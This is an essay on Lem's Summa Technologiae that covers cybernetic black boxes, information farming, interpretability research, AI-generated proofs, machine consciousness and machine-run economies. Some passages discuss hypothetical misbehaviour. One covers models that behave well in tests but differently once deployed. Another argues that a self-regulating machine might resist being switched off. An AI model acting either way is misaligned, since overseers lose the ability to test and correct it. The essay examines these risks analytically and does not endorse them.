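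Next Beer filled a tank with millions of *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that react to light. He used a lamp as the input and a light sensor as the output, but the *Euglena* tended to stop moving. Lem's iron-fed ciliates may be a mixture of these two experiments. Finally Beer tried a whole pond in a tank, and found its responses too ambiguous to control anything. In 1962, the year before Lem wrote the *Summa*, Beer reported that he still tinkered with the tank in the middle of the night. No pond ever ran a factory, and when Beer's group simulated an automatic rolling mill, the human managers had to stand in for the brain.

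Pask got further with chemistry. He placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of metallic iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so later current tended to follow the same path, while threads that carried no current dissolved. The dish therefore kept a trace of past currents. If Pask changed the pattern of currents for a while and then restored it, the threads tended to grow back into their earlier network. When he and Beer cut sections out of the threads, the gaps closed.

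One night in 1956 or 1957 the two men tried to make the dish respond to sound, although Pask had not designed it to. They hung a microphone out of a window over Baker Street in London to pick up the traffic. When the dish responded, they rewarded it with extra current, which let the threads grow more. Beer could not later remember exactly how they arranged this. Pask looked at the dish and said that it was growing an ear. Later he grew a network that responded to a tone of 50 hertz and, after more training, could tell it from one of 100 hertz. He grew other networks that detected magnetism or changes in acidity.

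Telling two tones apart is a one-bit selection, and a simple electrical filter can do it. The experiment is interesting because nobody had specified the sensor. It was a small working example of Ashby's scheme. The growing threads supplied the variety, and whatever passed the test received extra current as a reward. Beer's tanks had far more variety, but they may have failed because he never found a reliable way to show the organisms which behaviour he wanted.

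Lem's reason for calling the iron-fed colony a "homeostat", that it has inputs and outputs, is too weak, because a bucket of water with a heater and a thermometer has those too. To regulate something, the colony would have had to correct disturbances, which Beer's water fleas never did. Lem is more candid about the approach as a whole, admitting that it had not yet led to a breakthrough and that many cyberneticists opposed it.

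### The brain as a precedent

Lem's main evidence that people can live with such machines is that they already rely on brains they don't understand. In "The Black Box" he retells a children's rhyme about a centipede that is asked how it remembers which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth, and starves to death trying to work out the answer. People can't find out how their own brains work by looking inward either, as the mistaken theories of early psychologists show. Lem thinks this is because thinking helped our ancestors survive, while knowing how they thought did not.

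This is good evidence that people can use a device without understanding it, but weaker evidence that they should trust a new one. Brains went through hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, which removed many that failed at tasks vital to survival. Lem raises this objection himself, but treats it as a question of how long the machine would take to build. A machine that engineers produced much faster would also have a much shorter track record. In 1964 nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain, but doctors had been prescribing it for more than sixty years and knew fairly well what to expect.

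People also check one another's thinking. Scientists repeat each other's experiments, and a patient who doubts one doctor can ask a second. These checks work partly because people are so alike. A driving examiner does not ask whether the candidate can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, because nearly everyone who can drive round the block can do that too. The examiner could not assume this of a machine that had acquired its skill differently. Brown makes a similar point about current language models, whose abilities do not match human ones, which the field calls "jaggedness".

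If a machine far exceeded every person, other machines might have to check it. That would help only if they made different mistakes, for a reason Lem explains in a note about inbreeding to a later chapter. If several typesetting machines set the same text with errors in different places, a reader can compare the copies and recover the original. But if the machines share a design fault, every copy contains the same errors, and comparing them won't expose those errors. Black boxes that engineers bred by a single method could well share faults too.

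### Networks that nobody wrote

Today's neural networks come close to what Lem described. A network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Instead of writing the weights, developers start with random ones, feed in examples and measure the error in the output. They then calculate which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error, and repeat the process a vast number of times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain such systems, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

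In Ashby's terms, the examples supply most of the selection, and the measured error is the test. Training also resembles the lock with clicking dials, because the calculation shows which way to adjust each weight. This is a large part of why training takes weeks or months, whereas Lem feared that a technical evolution would need at least hundreds of thousands of years.

Brown credits Lem with anticipating the deep learning revolution, and this is partly right. Lem knew about perceptrons, the early neural networks of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In a passage that Brown quotes, he notes that a relatively simple algorithm can teach their randomly connected elements to recognise digits and letters, and he suggests that future perceptrons may help people understand intuition. He correctly expected that engineers could build very capable machines without first having a theory of how they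 would work. He was less right about where engineers should look for such machines, since in "The Black Box" he directs them to biochemistry, living cells and the molecular structure of solids, whereas neural networks run on digital chips, and written algorithms control their training and use.

Lem defines a black box as a device whose inner states nobody knows, but developers can read every number in a neural network. They can also run it twice on the same input, or switch off one part and see what changes, which no one can do as freely with a brain. They still cannot say what most of the numbers contribute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by identifying the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour.

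Researchers can now explain some behaviours of language models in detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes "induction heads", parts of a model that continue a pattern. Roughly, they find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Researchers have also worked out how a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary".

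Single neurons are harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity of the first into simpler features that people can recognise. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues list several faults in the method, including that the features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. They also warn that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

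Most of the detailed explanations cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* points out. They also mostly describe finished networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says much work remains on how and why training produces these mechanisms.

Lem expected the designer of a black box to remain ignorant of its workings, mainly because nobody would need to look inside if the inputs produced the right outputs. Barez and colleagues are concerned with a case where that reasoning fails, in which a model behaves well during testing but differently afterwards. Tests of behaviour can miss such a model, and they conclude in their survey that nobody yet knows whether current methods of looking inside are good enough to catch it.

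## Can knowledge be bred without anyone working it out?

Information farming, Lem's second way past the information barrier, would produce scientific theories without a scientist or a thinking machine. He describes it in a section of that name in chapter seven of the *Summa*, and models it on heredity. An egg cell contains instructions for building an animal that can live in a particular place, although nobody studied the place to write them.

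Lem uses a children's game to show how knowledge can be bred without anyone working it out. Each child gets a packet containing instructions and a cape in some shade of grey. The children put on their capes and run along a corridor with dark grey walls while a marksman at the window shoots peas at them. Those he hits drop out, and those who get through pass their packets to the next group. After a few rounds, most of the remaining capes are dark grey. A stranger could then guess the colour of the walls from the capes, though nobody wrote it down. If a factory mistake produces some spotted capes, the marksman soon hits their wearers. But if someone has put up spotted wallpaper, the spotted capes become the most common. The runners also learn to crouch and sprint, but that skill isn't in the packet, so the next group has to learn it again.

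The capes contain information only about what helped or hurt the runners. They match the walls but contain no information about what is behind the walls. Lem wants theories rather than survivors, so he replaces the law of natural selection with "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives."

### How to breed a theory

Lem's simplest model of a farm is a gravel riverbed. If the stones have to pass a series of barriers with round holes, only round stones reach the end. This makes order out of disorder, but a round stone represents only itself. A theory has to represent something else, so Lem connects his sieve to the part of the world the theory is about.

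Lem names no phenomenon, but storms can serve as an example. Scientists first decide which features of a storm matter. They then prepare several trillion large molecules that grow by picking up material from the liquid around them. From these they choose molecules whose early growth corresponds to the storm's early development. The later growth of each chosen molecule amounts to a prediction of how the storm will develop.

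The molecules flow into a container with a sieve. Instruments record the actual state of the storm, and the sieve turns the record into a second swarm of particles. A molecule that has grown into the right shape locks on to one of these particles and settles out, as an antibody does with the substance it fits. The molecules that settle out go on to another container, which tests them against a later state of the storm. Any molecule that passes every test has matched the whole course of the storm.

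So far the farm has only a model of one storm. Other lines of molecules model other storms, and Lem imagines seven hundred million cases in a class. A second generation of molecules then has to predict the growth of the first while ignoring some of the variables. The sieves remove those that predict wrongly because they ignore something important. If the last survivors have practically the same structure, Lem counts that structure as a theory of storms. Theories of different classes can then compete to produce more general ones. The most general would be a theory of everything, which he considers out of reach.

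To use such a theory, people could either translate its structure into a language they understand or set it growing from the present state of the world and see what it turns into. Growing it requires no more understanding than planting an apple tree. Lem says a scientist wants to know how the tree makes apples, whereas a technologist is content to pick them.

### Why not build an electronic scientist?

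Lem rejects what he calls an "electronic superman" because he doubts that the brain is a good model for a machine that does science. A skier's brain controls far more variables going downhill than a mathematician's does during a proof, but it does so automatically, and nobody can apply that ability to equations. Scientists can cooperate, but Lem says that in the end one person has to formulate the solution, not a "choir of scientists."

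Lem thinks Ashby's intelligence amplifier, which does not need to reason like a scientist, starts from too much variety. He accepts that random noise contains every answer, and says the air in his room must contain better statements on his subject than the ones he is writing. But he would rather start with less variety and more organisation, as a fertilised egg does, and let the theory develop.

Lem gives his best reason for preferring the farm at the end of the chapter on intellectronics, where he imagines a machine that presents people with a theory of society. The theory would have too many variables for anyone to keep in mind, and every shortened version would still be too long. Lem compares this with a tale of a king who asks a sage for knowledge. The sage brings a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, and each time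 it is too much for the king. If people must understand a theory before they can use it, more intelligent machines will only give them more to read. A farm would avoid this problem because its users need not read the theory.

That is a good argument against a machine that writes out equations, but not against the amplifier of the earlier chapter, which Lem also meant to work without formulas. The farm would still need scholars to choose the phenomena and the first set of variables. It could not select theories faster than events supplied the tests. Selecting theories about storms might take years, and selecting theories about how societies rise and fall would take centuries unless historians had already recorded the right quantities.

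### Variation, luck and an aunt

Lem knew that adding variables could make any automatic search for theories impractically long. He says a large computer performing a million operations a second could go through all the values of five variables in two hours, but six would take 30,000 such computers several dozen years. These figures roughly fit a count of possible rules. A count of values would not grow that much with one more variable. Five yes-or-no variables can combine in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways, and a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination, so there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, rules. Checking them at a million a second takes an hour and twelve minutes. Six variables give 2<sup>64</sup> rules, which would take 30,000 computers nearly twenty years.

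On that count, three trillion molecules could cover every rule for five variables about 700 times over, but only one in six million of the rules for six. Blind variation would therefore fail with as few as six variables. Evolution does better because slightly improved organisms leave more offspring, which vary in turn. Lem says early in the section that pieces of information should mutate and cross-breed, but his detailed procedure has no step in which the survivors multiply with small changes. It also discards any molecule that fails a test, even one that was nearly right. As he describes it, the farm is mostly a filter, which makes it closer to Ashby's selector than he admits.

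Molecules can also pass the tests by luck. If each test has two equally likely outcomes, half of the molecules will pass it by chance. Out of three trillion, about three would pass forty such tests in a row without representing anything. The remedy is to test the survivors many times on storms that played no part in their selection.

Even a fair test can select the wrong theories. Lem's example of an irrelevant detail is that a certain Mr. Smith met his aunt yesterday. A theory of human behaviour can ignore this, he says, but if the aunt told Mr. Smith that she was disinheriting him and he went mad with despair, it matters a great deal. A farm that bred its theories on ordinary days would have produced theories that leave out such meetings. Whoever chooses the test cases sets the criterion of selection, and the theory will be unreliable when a detail that made no difference in those cases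 becomes important.

Majewski instead finds a contradiction in the farm, which he calls a "programmed metascience". Lem wants to merge theory with practice, but he ends up with another theory, this time made of matter, which is only an instruction for building things. This is at most a mild fault, since Lem says plainly that he is designing a device that produces theories. He also suggests a separate kind of "working sperm" that would build objects, for instance from the sand of another planet. Majewski compares the farm with biocomputers and DNA data storage. DNA storage shows that a molecule can hold a text, but a stored text does not grow and is not tested.

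Lem calls the idea very primitive and says that he does not know how to build an information carrier or where to look for the material. He compares himself to a master who taught dragon fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon.

### Predictions without explanations

The next section of the *Summa*, "Linguistic Engineering", considers what would happen to understanding if such farms worked. Lem arranges languages on a scale. Heredity is at one end, as a purely "causal" language whose statements produce what they specify. A stretch of DNA helps to build an eye without describing one. At the other end, he imagines beings wired only to one another who exchange words for their own inner states. They would understand each other perfectly but could not affect anything outside. Human speech falls between these extremes because it both conveys understanding and has effects in the world.

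Lem expects machines to develop a new causal language that no one can follow, and science to produce predictions "stripped of 'explanations'". People would keep ordinary language for describing their experiences and deciding what is worth doing. He thinks it would be strange if human minds, which natural selection shaped for other purposes, could grasp every kind of order in the universe.

Whether people would then have knowledge depends partly on what a theory is for. Lem compares the concepts of physics to the rungs of a ladder that leads to an attic. The attic may hold something precious, but asking what the ladder means makes no sense. Majewski places him near conventionalism, the view that scientists partly choose their theories for convenience. If theories are only tools, like the ladder, a bred theory that predicts well does everything a theory needs to do.

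People can know what will happen without knowing why. Sailors predicted tides from the moon long before Newton explained the connection, and they surely knew when high water was due. But a rule learned in one harbour could be hours out in the next. Newton's theory explained why the moon and tides were connected, and later mathematicians could build on it to work out how the shape of a coast changes the tide. A farmed theory with a long record of success could let people know what will happen under familiar conditions. But they would not know which changes in those conditions would make it fail, which is what they most need to know to act on it.

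Lem also overrates the farm's advantage over mathematics. He says it could model the motion of three, five or six bodies that attract one another, which mathematics, strictly speaking, cannot do. No general formula gives their positions for all time, but a computer can calculate them step by step. Long predictions often fail mainly because tiny errors in the starting positions grow over time. The same errors would grow in a model that used molecules to imitate the bodies.

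### What people have bred

Evolutionary computation began about the time Lem was writing. In the early 1960s the American engineer Lawrence Fogel bred simple simulated machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. He changed them at random and kept those that predicted best, a method close to Lem's law for the farm.

Chemists later built something that looks more like his containers. In 1990 Andrew Ellington and Jack Szostak took a huge collection of random RNA molecules, kept those that stuck to a particular dye, copied them and repeated the selection. Roughly one molecule in ten billion could fold into a suitable shape, and nobody had to design those molecules. In Lem's terms, though, they are round stones, because they fit the dye but yield no predictions about it.

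Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson came closer to breeding a theory in 2009. Their program combined and mutated formulas until they fitted recordings of swinging pendulums, and it rediscovered known laws of mechanics as short equations that physicists could read. Countless formulas stay constant for trivial reasons, so Schmidt and Lipson rewarded those that also captured how changes in one variable related to changes in another. Choosing this test required a good idea of what a law of nature is like, although the program itself needed no knowledge of physics.

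Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, breeds computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the parents of the next. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needed 49. The model has learned from human code which changes are likely to help, so its proposals are closer to Lem's moderate, organised variety than to Ashby's random noise. But AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone can write an automatic test.

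### Proofs that nobody had understood

Mathematics has the best tests, and in October 2026 it provided a clear case of results without understanding. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day, and the next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even slightly better approximate solutions are hard to compute. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked a model for the main claims about one component, it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the text. She still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

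The proof checker Lean certified the proof, so mathematicians could know that the conjecture was true before any of them understood why. They still had to check that the formal statement matched what they meant, but that is much less work than following the proof. Lem's farm could never provide this certainty, because no number of successful forecasts proves that a theory of storms will be right about the next one.

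Understanding can also follow quickly. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis was false. The hypothesis had limited how fast any algorithm could solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post from the same week, accepts the result, although its author had not checked the proof. By then two researchers had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI had also arranged for three theorists to verify and study its proof, including the two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

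### The cheapest network

An algorithm published in November 2026 shows more exactly how people and a model can divide such work. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. But the time needed to sort the links grows faster than their number, *m*, and computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grew only in proportion to *m*.

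In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this on average with a method that makes random choices. For methods without random choices, the best proven bound was Bernard Chazelle's from 2000, which was *m* multiplied by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it would stay below five for any network anyone could build. The remaining gap had no practical importance, but closing it was a famous open problem.

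Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

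The order of events matches Lem's picture. The authors began with a result they had not derived and worked backwards until they understood it. But the result was a proof in ordinary mathematics, which they could check and rewrite. Lem feared that a simplified machine theory would lose part of its content and still be too hard, whereas a simplified proof, if it is correct, proves the same theorem. The model also worked on a question that people had posed, like the electronic scientist Lem rejected. The proof needed no evidence from nature, and Lem thought a farm of purely mathematical systems would be "extremely easy" to start and treated it as a warm-up for the real task.

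People and models divided the work differently in two other papers from that month. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), which also concerns spanning trees, Claude Opus 5.5 found the initial algorithm, and the authors replaced one of its subroutines and simplified the rest. In *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), the authors already had a slightly weaker theorem when GPT-6 Astra suggested that a stronger one was true and proposed an approach. They then developed a proof with a substantially different structure, so much of the model's contribution was the suggestion that the stronger theorem was worth trying to prove.

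An older algorithm for the cable problem is more like the farm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved that, apart from a constant factor, no method that works by comparing prices could be faster, but they could not say how fast it was. The method searches through all possible procedures for very small pieces of the network and keeps the best, so nobody has to design that procedure or know how many steps it takes. For twenty-four years anyone could run the method and get the right answer without knowing whether its running time was proportional to *m*. If the 2026 algorithm also works only by comparing prices, as the standard form of the problem requires, the older method must have been that fast all along. Test runs could not have established this, because the claim covers networks of every size.

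## Would such a machine have a mind or wants of its own?

Lem wanted results from the amplifier and the information farm, and his plans required neither to have a mind. In "Scientific Myths", he calls the dispute over whether anyone could build artificial people pointless, comparing them to gold that physicists can make but have no use for. In the same passage, he dismisses the fear that thinking machines will rise against people.

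### Artificial people

Lem says cybernetics is haunted by the medieval myth of the homunculus, the little man whom alchemists hoped to make in a flask. Philosophers and cyberneticists were debating whether an artificial brain could have the characteristics of a human mind. Those who said it could not believed they were defending human superiority. Lem replies that this defence would make sense only if someone meant to replace people throughout civilisation, and nobody did.

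Lem expects the quarrel to fade as an old one in biology did. Preformists thought an embryo started as a tiny complete animal, while epigeneticists thought its parts formed one after another. Biologists stopped arguing in those terms once they knew that an egg contains instructions for building an animal.

The comparison with gold is a good argument against building exact copies of people, which would be expensive and which nobody needs. It is a weaker argument against building machines that resemble people in some respects. Lem admits one exception later in the chapter, when he mentions the robot brothels in a novel by Fritz Leiber. He missed a more important one, today's language models. Developers train them on text that people wrote, because it is plentiful and contains so much knowledge. The models therefore talk much like people, although nobody set out to copy a brain.

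Lem traces the fear of a machine revolt to another old myth, a satanic one, and promises that no intelligence amplifier will turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He thinks both myths come from imagining that machines think like people. But he says nobody knows whether machines beyond some threshold of complexity will start to show a "personality" of their own. Such a personality would be as unlike a human one as a human body is unlike a fusion cell, and he warns that people should expect dangers they cannot yet imagine.

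### The planet-sized gramophone

Engineers only want to know whether a machine works, not whether it is conscious, so Lem expects conscious machines to appear by accident, if at all. In "The Ghost in the Machine" he explains why consciousness would matter to everyone else. Scrapping an old machine that costs too much to repair would kill someone if the machine were conscious, but otherwise would only destroy an object, like throwing out a gramophone. A plea for mercy would not prove that the machine was conscious, since anyone can fit a gramophone with a record that cries "Oh, please, save my life!"

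Lem would test whether a machine is conscious by holding a conversation with it. He takes the method from the English mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should question an unseen partner and try to tell whether it was a person or a machine. Turing meant this game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague. According to Picha (2021) in *The Gramophone*, Turing was looking for the best public grounds for crediting a machine with a mind, whereas Lem treats humanlike conversation as an infallible sign of consciousness. Lem's claim is much stronger, because people can have the best available grounds for a belief and still be wrong.

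Lem tests his claim by imagining a gramophone the size of a planet, which holds a hundred trillion recorded answers. The sound of a question starts the matching record, and the machine understands none of the words. If it could pass the test, the test would be useless, so Lem's judge tells it a joke. The machine can reply with recorded laughter. A little later, the judge asks whether it remembers the joke, and then asks it to retell it in its own words. To prepare for that, the designer would have to record replies to whole conversations as well as to single questions.

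Lem is right that nobody could build a gramophone that passes. A hundred trillion recorded answers are far more than anyone gives in a lifetime, but they are too few to cover every possible conversation. If the judge has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there are 1,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible conversations after five turns, which is ten times the number of recordings. After ten turns there are 10<sup>30</sup>.

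Picha identifies the gramophone with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, now known as Blockhead. He also considers the gramophone a forerunner of John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. Searle imagined himself following rules written in English for matching and arranging Chinese characters he couldn't understand. His written replies would pass for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise pass Turing's test without understanding anything.

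Lem answered Searle in *Mystery of the Chinese Room* (1996). He describes a sheet of English text that someone turns face down and cuts into differently shaped pieces. Another person can reassemble the sheet by shape alone, without suspecting that there is writing on the other side. Lem agrees with Searle that such a procedure involves no understanding. But as Picha reconstructs his reply, the room, like the gramophone, would fail an unrestricted test, so we can't draw conclusions from it about machines that could pass.

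This reply works against a store of recordings, but not against Searle's room. Searle's rules can be any program, including one that keeps notes on the conversation and retells jokes. Lem thought that an ordinary digital machine would one day pass the test. A person with enough time and paper could carry out that machine's program by hand. If the machine can pass, the room can too, although each reply might take centuries. Lem would then have to say either that the room understands or that passing the test is not enough to show understanding.

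Picha finds a related gap in the *Summa*, which never explains how symbols come to mean anything to the machine. Lem has the designer give it the ability to recognise that "Was it nice outside yesterday?" and "Did you have beautiful weather yesterday?" mean the same thing. Picha adds that by 1996 Lem doubted that talking like a person was enough to prove a mind.

### Ten thousand machines in a museum

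After the judge exposes his gramophone, Lem's designer builds a better model, sends the old one to a museum, and continues until he has built ten thousand, from a jukebox to a thinking machine. Model 7,852 can say that a joke was funny but not why, while model 9,973 can explain it. Many people can't explain a joke either, yet nobody doubts that they are conscious. Lem therefore asks at which model consciousness began.

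This is a new form of the ancient paradox of the bald man. Pulling out a single hair never makes a man with a full head of hair bald, yet pulling out one after another eventually does. Lem concludes that the first model has no consciousness, the last has full consciousness, and those in between have progressively more of it. He adds that disease or surgery can gradually weaken the consciousness of a living brain.

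The paradox shows that a word can lack a sharp boundary, but not that consciousness comes in degrees, because small changes in a cause can produce a sudden change in the effect. Water that warms gradually still starts to boil at a particular temperature. Lem also ranks his machines by how well they converse, just after insisting that the question is not whether a machine is intelligent. His remark about disease is better evidence, but it concerns brains that were conscious to begin with. Even if Lem is right that consciousness comes in degrees, the scrapyard owner still needs to know how much of it makes scrapping a machine wrong.

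Lem also doesn't think that consciousness has an exact location. He imagines dividing an electric brain into blocks and sending them to Moscow, Paris, Melbourne and Yokohama. Separately, the blocks are "psychologically dead". When telephone wires connect them, they form one personality, which depends on all four cities but is in none of them. Nor does it stretch between them the way the Vistula stretches from the Tatra Mountains to the Baltic. Lem says the same is true of a human brain. Its blood vessels are inside the brain but not inside consciousness, and nobody can say that consciousness sits a little above the ears. He regards consciousness as spread over the activity of the whole network.

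That seems a sensible way to talk about location, and it removes one bad reason for denying that machines could be conscious, which is that nobody can find the place inside them where consciousness happens. But it does not explain why a network's activity should feel like anything. The telephone system that connects Moscow with Melbourne is also a network, and Lem gives no rule for deciding which networks have experiences.

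### Machines that believe

Lem proposes building machines that might become religious. In "Belief and Information", he first defines "belief" broadly as acting on incomplete information as if it were complete. A dog that salivates when a bell rings "believes" that food is coming, because food has always followed the bell. An animal that waited for certainty would never do anything, so every homeostat that has to act needs beliefs in this sense. Experience confirms or corrects most of them.

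A false belief may survive because it helps the person who holds it. Lem says that a doctor can paint a patient's warts with a neutral dye and announce with authority that they will disappear, and they often do. The doctor couldn't treat his own warts this way, because he knows the dye does nothing. Lem writes that faith may heal the believer but can't change the world outside him.

Lem calls a belief metaphysical when no new information can disturb it. His example is the lamas of Ladakh, who pray on mountaintops for rain. When the drought continues, the faithful conclude that hostile spirits are interfering. Lem makes a similar claim of his own, that he can move a mountain with a demon's help unless an antidemon prevents it. He does not consider an untested idea metaphysical if the person who holds it is willing to let facts decide. Einstein's late attempt at a unified field theory had no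 testable consequences yet, but Lem still counts it as science because facts could in principle settle it.

"The Beliefs of Electric Brains" describes an experiment to find out how such beliefs start. The experimenters build homeostats with senses, some means of acting and an empty brain, program no beliefs into them, and leave them free to change their goals. In the simplest version, a single digital machine contains both the homeostats and their surroundings, much as a sleeper's brain contains a palace and the people walking about in it. The experimenters can then change the homeostats' bodies or their world, for example by making one world strictly regular and allowing miracles in another.

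Lem expects homeostats with frail bodies to console themselves with the thought of a perfect life elsewhere. A homeostat that realised how little it knew might come to believe that full knowledge would follow death, and so decide that it had an immortal soul. Curiosity about where the world came from could lead it to believe in a creator. Some homeostats would become atheists, and the believers would have schisms. Lem suggests that even a homeostat that expected to live for ever might turn to religion if it came to see its endless life as an obstacle to reaching a better world, and might then kill itself to get there.

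He wanted to discover general rules for how religions arise, and which kinds of body and world favour which beliefs. The experiment was not meant to disprove religion. Lem says explicitly that tracing a belief to a need for consolation leaves open whether the belief is true. People discovered America while looking for India, so they might discover God while looking for a justification of their own existence. (Kołakowski still thought that metaphysics needed defending against him.)

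The comparison between worlds is the most promising part. If homeostats believed in miracles just as often in worlds where none occurred, evidence would have little to do with the belief. The prediction about souls is shakier. Lem derives it from a "natural drive" for complete knowledge, but his blank homeostats start with only a tendency to adapt to their surroundings, and a machine can adapt very well without wanting to know everything. As for the search for a creator, any homeostat that concluded that somebody had made its world would be right.

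Lem made this into a story, "Non Serviam", in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), a collection of reviews of imaginary books. The book under review is by a Professor Dobb, who has created "personoids", intelligent beings that live entirely inside a computer and know nothing of him. They debate whether they have a maker. One argues that a just God could not punish anyone for unbelief after leaving His existence in doubt. Dobb thinks he has no right to their love or service. He also knows that his university will eventually object to the electricity bills and make him switch off the machine, which will end their world. Lem is again asking his question about the scrapyard, this time about a whole society instead of one old machine.

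### Wants without selfishness

"Non serviam" means "I will not serve", words traditionally attributed to Satan, so the story contains a kind of rebellion. The personoids can't harm anyone because they can't reach anything outside the computer. Lem's claim that machines won't revolt also has to hold for machines that can affect the outside world.

He gives his reasons most clearly at the end of the chapter, in "Doubts and Antinomies". He says machines that manage a society will show no egoism or desire for power, because only persons can have such traits. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever machine must be ambitious, since people want power partly because of how their ancestors lived, and a machine with a different history need not share that desire. According to lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, writing the lectures of his fictional supercomputer Golem XIV later persuaded Lem that a brain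 could exist without a personality.

But in "Scientific Myths" Lem had allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might develop a personality. If it did, nothing in his argument rules out egoism. The personality would be very unlike a human one, but its wants could still conflict with human wants, and people would find them harder to predict.

Lem's religious machines make the denial harder to maintain. They choose their own goals. Lem expects a machine that grew up among religious people to adopt their faith and demand the same religious rights, which would lead to conflicts. He also imagines that the more advanced homeostats would leave simpler ones out of their hopes of salvation, as Christians leave out animals, but he does not discuss what they would think of people.

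Even if Lem is right that no machine will ever become selfish, a machine might still try to prevent people from switching it off. In "Belief and Information" he says that a homeostat's existence is in danger if the quantities it regulates go outside their limits. If one of those quantities is the machine's power supply, it would try to counteract a person reaching for the switch as a thermostat counteracts a cold draught, without any resentment or ambition. A builder could leave the power supply out of the regulated quantities, but a machine that has to keep a steel mill running can't do so once it is switched off, so protecting the mill may involve protecting the machine.

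How dangerous this is depends on what the machine can do to stop someone from switching it off. Ashby's homeostat, with its four magnetic needles, could do nothing. Lem's amplifier was supposed to find solutions that its designers could neither foresee nor follow, and some of those might work against the designers. Lem knew that machines could do harm without intending to, and elsewhere in the chapter he describes people losing control of their society to machines that are not hostile to them.

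## What happens when an optimising machine steers a society?

Lem thought a machine could badly harm a society by doing its job well. In "The Morality of Homeostats", he starts with a small case, Stafford Beer's plan to give a steel mill a "brain" that would keep production steady however much the price of coal, the supply of workers or the demand for steel changed. Beer modelled the mill on a living organism, making it a homeostat, or self-regulating system.

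Some experts objected that the model lacked "religion". An organism's only measure of value is its own survival, and no biologist calls a predator wicked for eating its prey. Lem asks whether a steel mill that worked on this principle would have the right to devour its competitors, and what it should do if the world stopped needing steel. It might switch to making plastic, but survival alone gives it no reason to prefer the most useful product to the most profitable one.

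Beer answered that a board of owners would oversee the brain and set its policy. Lem thinks this only appears to solve the problem. If the mill would run best with fewer workers, the brain will dismiss some, and that is a moral decision even if the owners chose the policy. The owners could require a manager's approval before each such step, but then the mill would no longer regulate itself, and managers often can't foresee the consequences either. Without that requirement, one mill might perform its task so well that it bankrupts all its competitors and the national economy collapses.

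The builder could also add rules, such as labour law, to what Lem calls the machine's "axiomatic kernel". He compares moral systems with geometries, in which people agree on some axioms and deduce the rest. Labour law would protect the workers, but the machine might then do more harm to rival firms or to steelmakers in other countries. If the mill had to save a million a month without cutting wages, the savings would have to come from somewhere else. The machine couldn't warn anyone of the harm, because it has no way to detect it. Lem adds that a machine designed to protect both workers and competitors would be a different device and a less efficient producer. In a market, a firm using it might therefore lose to a firm whose machine lacked those protections.

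### Why people would hand over control

The obvious remedy is another machine to supervise the ones that run the mills. It would make them obey labour law, deal fairly with competitors and keep unemployment down, but it would not rule people. Lem calls government by machines "electrocracy", and in "The Dangers of Electrocracy" it begins as this safety measure.

In "Doubts and Antinomies" Lem gives a more general reason. The more complex a system is, the more regulation it needs. To keep one person alive, blood cells must deliver oxygen to billions of places at every moment. People control very little of this, because nature supplies the regulation ready-made. Nobody will supply ready-made regulation for a complex society, and Lem thinks that human brains will not have enough variety to regulate it.

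Technology also protects a society from outside disturbances but exposes it to failures of the technology itself. A medieval city needed only food and water, whereas a power cut in Manhattan stopped the lifts and the underground trains. A patient whose heart depends on an implanted device needs someone to supply the batteries. A society like this can't leave its regulation to chance, so it hands one process after another to machines that manage them better.

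The machine at the top needs a target, which in Lem's main example is to maintain a high standard of living for the whole population. It learns from its mistakes, so it may first lead the country through several terrible crises. Its instructions may also conflict. For instance, it can't automate production and reduce unemployment at the same time unless someone pays to retrain the workers. Even if it had more knowledge than all the economists of the capitalist world combined, its knowledge would still be incomplete. Its designers can't list its steps in advance, because it finds them by searching for whatever keeps the target steady.

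### Teeth, hair and the birth rate

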